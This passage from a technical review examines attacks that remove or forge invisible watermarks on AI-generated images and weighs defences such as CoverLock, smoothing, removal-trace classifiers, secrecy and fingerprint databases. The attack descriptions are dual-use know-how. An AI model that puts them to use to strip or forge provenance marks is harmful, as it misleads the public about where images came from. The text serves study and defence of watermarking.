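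In some tests, the queries were ordinary inputs that the processing network changes. On the image-editing task, the inverse network still removed the mark but badly damaged the picture. The forward copy left the mark in place and brought back parts of the unedited input. Both networks had presumably learned a mixture of the editing and the marking, with no way to separate them.

An attacker may not need the owner's photographs. The hiding network marks every image it receives, so any image that the processing network leaves unchanged gives a valid unmarked and marked pair. The attacker can choose queries that resemble the images they want to remove the watermark from. A mismatch would matter more if they learned the watermark from photographs and then tried to remove it from X-rays.

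The team suggests screening queries to prevent the attack. The service would compare each input with the processing network's output and, if the two were nearly identical, return the input unmarked with a warning. The attacker would learn nothing about the hiding network from that query. But people often ask an editing service to change only a small part of a picture, and a strict screen would block some of those requests. With a looser screen, an attacker could request a small edit and study the mark in the rest of the picture.

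## Defences and what they cost

Most defences address either removal or forgery, and several make the other attack slightly easier. A provider can make each mark depend on its picture, train against known attacks, change how the decoder reads a picture, look for traces of removal, or keep more of the system private. These defences reduce image quality, require more computing, or cause missed marks or false alarms.

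### Tying the message to the picture

A copied watermark works because the decoder accepts the same signal in any picture. Some encoder and decoder designs prevent this, but a provider with a working system may not want to rebuild it. CoverLock, which Dong and colleagues propose in their work on residual transferability, changes only the message, so the provider can keep its existing encoder and decoder.

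CoverLock computes a string of bits *b*(*x*) from the picture *x*, as long as the message *m*. It then flips each message bit where the code has a 1, an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), and the encoder embeds the result, *p*. To check a picture *x′*, the decoder reads *p̂*, and CoverLock computes the code again and flips the bits back:

$$p=m\oplus b(x),\qquad \hat m=\hat p\oplus b(x')$$

Suppose a forger copies the mark perfectly to an unrelated picture *y*. The decoder still reads *p*, but CoverLock combines it with the code *b*(*y*) instead of *b*(*x*) and gets *m* ⊕ *b*(*x*) ⊕ *b*(*y*). If the two codes agree on half their bits, only half the message bits are correct, as in an unmarked picture.

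The code has to survive compression and cropping but differ between pictures. Dong's team computes it with DINOv2, a public vision network, and a small network they trained on about 95,000 MS-COCO photographs. The training makes the codes of a photograph and its distorted copy more similar, and the codes of different photographs less similar. It uses no watermarks or forgeries, so the same module can work with different encoders and with messages of up to 256 bits.

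The team tested CoverLock on CIN, MBRS and VINE, whose residuals are all easy to copy, with detectors set to give fewer than one false alarm in a million. The table shows the average share of forgeries accepted. The alternatives to CoverLock were a classifier trained to spot forgeries and an image code from 2006.

| Forgery method | Classifier | 2006 image code | CoverLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| True residual from one picture | 12.2% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
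| Averaging 100 marked pictures | 14.2% | 26.8% | 0.02% |
| Preference model, one marked picture | 65.4% | 1.6% | 0.06% |

The classifier was trained on forgeries made with true residuals, and it missed most of those made with the preference model, whose estimated residuals look different. CoverLock doesn't depend on what the forgery looks like.

The defence introduces errors, because an error in either the decoder's output or the image code now makes the message bit wrong. Averaged over six ordinary distortions, bit accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.6% for CIN, from 92.6% to 89.4% for MBRS and from 91.6% to 87.8% for VINE.

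CIN's message has 30 bits, and at that false-alarm rate at least 28 of them must match. If errors were independent, the drop in CIN's bit accuracy from 99.4% to 94.6% would reduce the share of genuine pictures that pass from almost all to about 78%. Longer messages leave more room for errors. With the 256-bit MBRS mark, the detector still accepted about 92% of genuine pictures.

Binding does not help against removal, because the signal in the pixels is just as easy to erase. Any wrong bits that the image code adds also work in the attacker's favour.

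Dong and colleagues did not test attackers who design their forgeries around CoverLock. Such an attacker might pick a target picture that resembles the source, or alter the target until its code is closer to the source's. The code is also designed to tolerate modest edits, so a genuine marked picture may well keep a valid mark after someone changes a face or street sign in it.

Gowal and colleagues describe how SynthID ties the mark to the picture during training, using extra loss terms that make a mark taken from one picture less likely to work in another. Their published tests cover image quality and everyday distortions, but not forgery. For diffusion watermarks, SemBind ties the mark to the picture's meaning, and CSGuard constrains the intermediate codes the model produces.

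### Training against known attacks

Providers already train their networks on random distortions, and they can train them on attacks too. In adversarial training, each step looks for the change that most harms the current decoder, then trains the networks to withstand it. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that this protects only against the attacks included in training. They cite earlier work in which a strong attack still removed watermarks made by adversarially trained networks without visibly damaging the images.

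SynthID may be an example of a watermark whose protection doesn't extend far beyond the attacks its engineers prepared for. Gowal's team made sure that it withstood weaker, readily available regeneration models, such as VAEs. In the MarkNull researchers' small test, VAE regeneration was the only one of eight advanced attacks that failed to remove the mark. These results fit that pattern, although the two teams may have tested different versions of SynthID.

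VINE's designers wanted its watermark to survive generative editing, but running a diffusion model at every training step would be very slow. They noticed that such editing affects an image's frequencies much as blurring does, so they trained with blur instead. They also built the encoder from a pretrained image generator to keep the watermark hard to see. VINE's low-frequency signal remained readable after most regeneration attacks.

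In Dong and colleagues' tests, VINE kept at least 99.7% of its bits under noise, blur, compression and changes of brightness or contrast, but it was vulnerable to geometric changes. Cropping to 80% of the picture's area reduced its bit accuracy to 50%, which is chance. VINE also does not survive every generative edit. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports that after its diffusion attacks, the decoders for VINE, StegaStamp and TrustMark would label nearly all pictures as unmarked.

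Combined distortions are another weak point. Gowal and colleagues tested WAM against 30 everyday distortions at their strongest settings. Its detector found 76% of marks after geometric changes, the hardest individual category, but only 56% after several kinds of distortion were combined. SynthID's partner variant found at least 99.9% in each individual category and 98% after combinations.

Making a watermark resist more attacks usually makes it more visible or its decoder less accurate. StegaStamp was among the most robust systems in several of Gowal's categories, but human raters found visible artefacts in its images more often than in any other system's.

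Robust training can also help forgers, since a decoder that reads damaged marks will accept imperfect copies. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* makes a related argument about identity. In its comparison, the residuals of pictures from four HiDDeN users clustered by user, so an attacker might be able to sort marked pictures by owner without a decoder.

### Reading many noisy copies

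Jiang and colleagues offer a guarantee that covers any attack that changes the picture only slightly, including attacks not yet invented. Their method, randomised smoothing, works with any existing decoder. The detector makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, and decodes them all. In the version that worked best, it compares each decoded message with the provider's and takes the median bit accuracy.

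Let *Q*(*q*) be the bit accuracy below which a share *q* of the noisy copies fall, so that the median is *Q*(0.5). For every possible change *δ* whose total size is less than *R*, the smoothed bit accuracy BA satisfies

$$Q\big(\Phi(-R/\sigma)\big)\ \le\ \mathrm{BA}(x+\delta)\ \le\ Q\big(\Phi(R/\sigma)\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_2<R$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of the change is its Euclidean length, which adds up the changes to all pixel values. If *R* equals *σ*, Φ(−1) is 0.16, so no change of that size can remove the mark as long as at least 84% of the noisy copies pass the detector's threshold. For twice that size, about 98% must pass, and for three times, 99.9%. The upper limit rules out forgery in the same way when few enough noisy copies of an unmarked picture pass.

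The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the message, both networks and the smoothing procedure. It is closely related to Zhao and colleagues' proof that regeneration removes watermarks. Both rely on noise to make two versions of a picture hard to distinguish. In the regeneration attack, these are the marked picture and its clean original, while in smoothing they are the picture before and after an attack.

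An invisible watermark can't have a large certified radius, because subtracting the residual turns a marked picture into its clean original, which the detector should not flag. The guarantee against removal therefore can't extend to changes as large as the watermark. Regeneration that leaves a PSNR of 25 decibels changes a picture more than five times as much as a watermark with a PSNR of 40 decibels does. Shifting a detailed picture slightly also produces a large Euclidean distance.

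Hu and colleagues' transferred perturbations were also larger than the certified sizes, so they could defeat smoothed versions of HiDDeN and StegaStamp. Smoothing made the attack slightly less effective at some ensemble sizes, and Jiang's team also found that it improved HiDDeN's resistance to known attacks.

A detector that reads 100 noisy copies of a picture needs about 100 times as much computing as one that reads the picture once. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, because websites will eventually check most of the pictures people share. The extra computing could therefore be expensive for a large provider.

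### Looking for traces of removal

A provider can accept that some marks will be removed and look for signs of removal instead. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue that an attacker needs to evade the watermark detector and also make the picture pass as ordinary. The picture won't pass if another detector can recognise the removal tool.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of six watermark removers, in most cases on tens of thousands of the remover's outputs. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, these classifiers detected between 99.1% and 99.95% of new outputs. A single classifier trained on all six removers detected 97.6%.

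Classifiers sometimes learn irrelevant differences, so the researchers checked for several. UnMarker, which adjusts pixels to disrupt the features that carry a mark, produced larger files than the clean pictures, and file size alone distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.765. When the researchers saved everything in a format with a constant file size, the image classifier did just as well. They also ran clean pictures through light versions of the five removers that use a generative model. The classifiers flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these pictures, so light generative processing was not enough to explain the results.

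They then measured how often a single output met all the attacker's requirements. They tested each of five removers on 150 pictures marked with PRC, the semantic watermark that uses an error-correcting code. They counted a picture as close enough to the original if its LPIPS was at most 0.35. That threshold is generous, because imprinting visibly altered small faces at an LPIPS of 0.25 or less.

| Remover | How it works | Mark removed | Close to original | Escaped classifier | All three |
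|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | Optimises the pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | Regenerates with control modules | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues' attack | Adds noise and regenerates | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | Alters the recovered noise and regenerates | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks in the Sand | Repaints small random patches | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues' attack removed this mark from only one picture in 750, yet the classifier recognised the attack's output every time. Detecting traces of processing therefore does not show that the mark was removed.

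Goonatilake and Ateniese also tried to make the removal harder to detect. They repainted patches as before, but used two classifiers of their own to choose the versions that looked least like attacked pictures. Of the 30 results, 26 had lost the watermark, but a third classifier that had not been used to choose versions flagged all 26 as attacked. It did not flag the other four, which still carried the watermark.

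Watermark removal may not always leave traces. The researchers prove that in an idealised model, a remover can keep a picture's content and redraw the remaining detail so that its outputs follow exactly the same distribution as clean pictures. No detector could then do better than chance at telling the two apart. Nobody yet knows how to build such a remover for real images.

The classifiers are also less reliable on pictures that have been compressed, as often happens in ordinary sharing. For UnMarker, detection at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 99.8% to 93.3% after JPEG compression at quality 85, and to 74.5% at quality 75. Training on compressed pictures might reduce this drop. Some removals also look the same as ordinary editing. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite work in which cropping and resizing erased a PRC-style mark, and people crop pictures for many innocent reasons.

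### Removers the classifier has not seen

Goonatilake and Ateniese say their experiments do not establish whether these classifiers would recognise a new remover. One of their results suggests that transfer may be limited. A simple classifier using the combined network's internal features could tell the clean pictures and the outputs of the six removers from one another with 97% accuracy. The removers evidently leave different traces, although some of the difference comes from the pictures they started with.

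In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a network to detect traces of processing in a picture's fine detail, frequencies and compression blocks. They trained a separate version for each of 23 ways of processing a marked picture, with only 100 processed examples each. At a 1% false alarm rate, average detection was between 83% and 88%. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, it was about 92% on watermarks used in training and 84% on new ones, so detection carries over fairly well to unfamiliar watermarks. However, each version was tested only on the kind of processing it was trained on.

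These figures are somewhat optimistic. The team chose each threshold on the test pictures themselves, and each comparison used only 100 unprocessed pictures, so a false-alarm rate of 1% meant a single picture. Running all 23 versions on every upload would also raise the false-alarm rate, to about 21% if each version wrongly flagged 1% of pictures independently. Even one classifier with a 1% rate would wrongly flag 10,000 pictures a day if it handled the million daily checks that Google's watermark detector receives.

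Twelve of the 23 processes were ordinary signal or geometric changes, so a positive result shows that someone processed the picture but not why. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend treating it as a reason for further checks, not as proof of malicious removal.

*Vanishing Watermarks* found no obvious, consistent artefacts after diffusion-based removal, which seems to conflict with both papers. This is weak evidence that the traces are absent, because a network trained on many examples can learn traces that an inspection misses. The paper also discusses whether a garbled message could reveal that a mark was once there, which is difficult because decoders return random bits for pictures that never had a mark.

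An attacker can adapt to a fixed classifier. Goonatilake and Ateniese used full access to a classifier to make small changes to 6,000 CtrlRegen+ outputs, and 99.97% of the altered pictures scored below its usual decision threshold. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures separated them from clean ones perfectly, and attacks on the retrained classifiers in later rounds succeeded less than 2% of the time. The defender can therefore respond by retraining, but needs examples of the new attack first, and the pictures may have spread by then.

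### Keeping the method and detector private

Keeping a new watermarking method secret, as Hu and colleagues suggest, counters attacks that start from a close copy of the provider's networks. It also hinders re-watermarking, because Bulychev and colleagues' watermark classifier can't identify a method it wasn't trained on.

Keeping a watermarking method secret does much less against attacks that don't rely on knowing it. Regeneration removed SynthID, and WMCopier forged the watermark of Amazon's Titan, without any knowledge of the watermarking networks. Attackers can get examples of a service's watermark from the marked pictures it releases.

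Relying on a secret method also goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that only the key should need to stay secret, which Cao and colleagues apply to watermarks. The rule is especially sensible for watermarks because a leaked method is hard to replace. Gowal and colleagues explain that a provider can update a decoder at any time but can't change the marks in pictures already online. New decoders must still recognise the old marks, so any weakness in those marks remains.

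Neural watermarks fit the principle poorly, because anyone with the decoder can compute small changes that defeat it, so the decoder itself has to be kept secret. PRC comes closer, because without the key its pictures are supposed to be indistinguishable from unmarked ones. But Goonatilake and Ateniese cite a 2026 attack that can tell a practical version's pictures from unmarked ones in about 2²² (four million) operations, which is very little work for a computer. The attack breaks the property the design relies on, though it does not by itself remove or forge the mark.

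Gowal and colleagues test SynthID against stronger attackers than they expect, including some with full access, but do not claim that it withstands them all. They aim to make attacks without access to the networks too expensive to carry out at scale. The threats they consider include removing and forging watermarks, copying the networks and extracting secret keys.

Several of the proposed precautions limit what marked pictures reveal. The same prompt and random seed should always give the same marked picture, so that an attacker can't generate it repeatedly and compare the marks. Pictures that are similar but not identical should carry different marks. The provider can also leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, because a marked plain grey picture would expose the watermark's residual almost directly, but it then can't identify those pictures later.

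Changing keys regularly would limit how many pictures an attacker can collect under each one, which should weaken averaging and WMCopier. Gowal and colleagues describe successive versions of the encoder but no schedule for changing keys. If the detector had to try every old key, it would raise more false alarms. A detector that requires 26 matches in a 30-bit message raises about 6 false alarms per 100,000 pictures with one key, and about 600 with 100 keys. Bringing that rate back below 10 would require 28 matches, and an attacker could then remove the mark by flipping three bits instead of five.

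Restricting access to the detector has become harder. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues described a verification service for trusted testers. The following month Google let the public check images in its Gemini app, and in October 2026 it opened a separate portal to anyone with a login. Daily limits still prevent the long series of queries that many attacks need, and services can also reveal less in each answer, as the decoder gradient shield tries to do. But a provider that keeps its detector fully private loses much of the benefit of watermarking, because journalists and the public can't use it to check images.

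### Checking against other records

Gowal's team explored keeping a database of fingerprints, short numerical descriptions of the pictures a provider has generated. The provider can then require a picture to carry the right watermark and match a stored fingerprint. A genuine photograph with a copied watermark passes the first check but should fail the second, because the provider didn't generate it.

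Unlike CoverLock, fingerprints could also help after a watermark has been removed. A regenerated picture has lost its watermark but still resembles the original, so a fingerprint search may find a match. The provider has to choose, though, between requiring both a watermark and a match, which makes forgery harder, and accepting a match alone, which catches more removals but produces more false alarms.

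False alarms are the main weakness of similarity search, and they increase as the database grows. Storing a fingerprint for every picture is also expensive, so Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited time. After that, the search would no longer detect forged watermarks or identify older pictures whose watermarks had been removed.

Anyone can strip signed metadata from a file, and people often do so by accident, but forging a valid signature requires the signer's private key. If a camera signs a photograph when it is taken, the photographer can use that signature to dispute a forged AI watermark. The EU's voluntary code calls for providers to use signed metadata as well as watermarks, but an attacker can still remove both by regenerating the picture and saving it as a new file.
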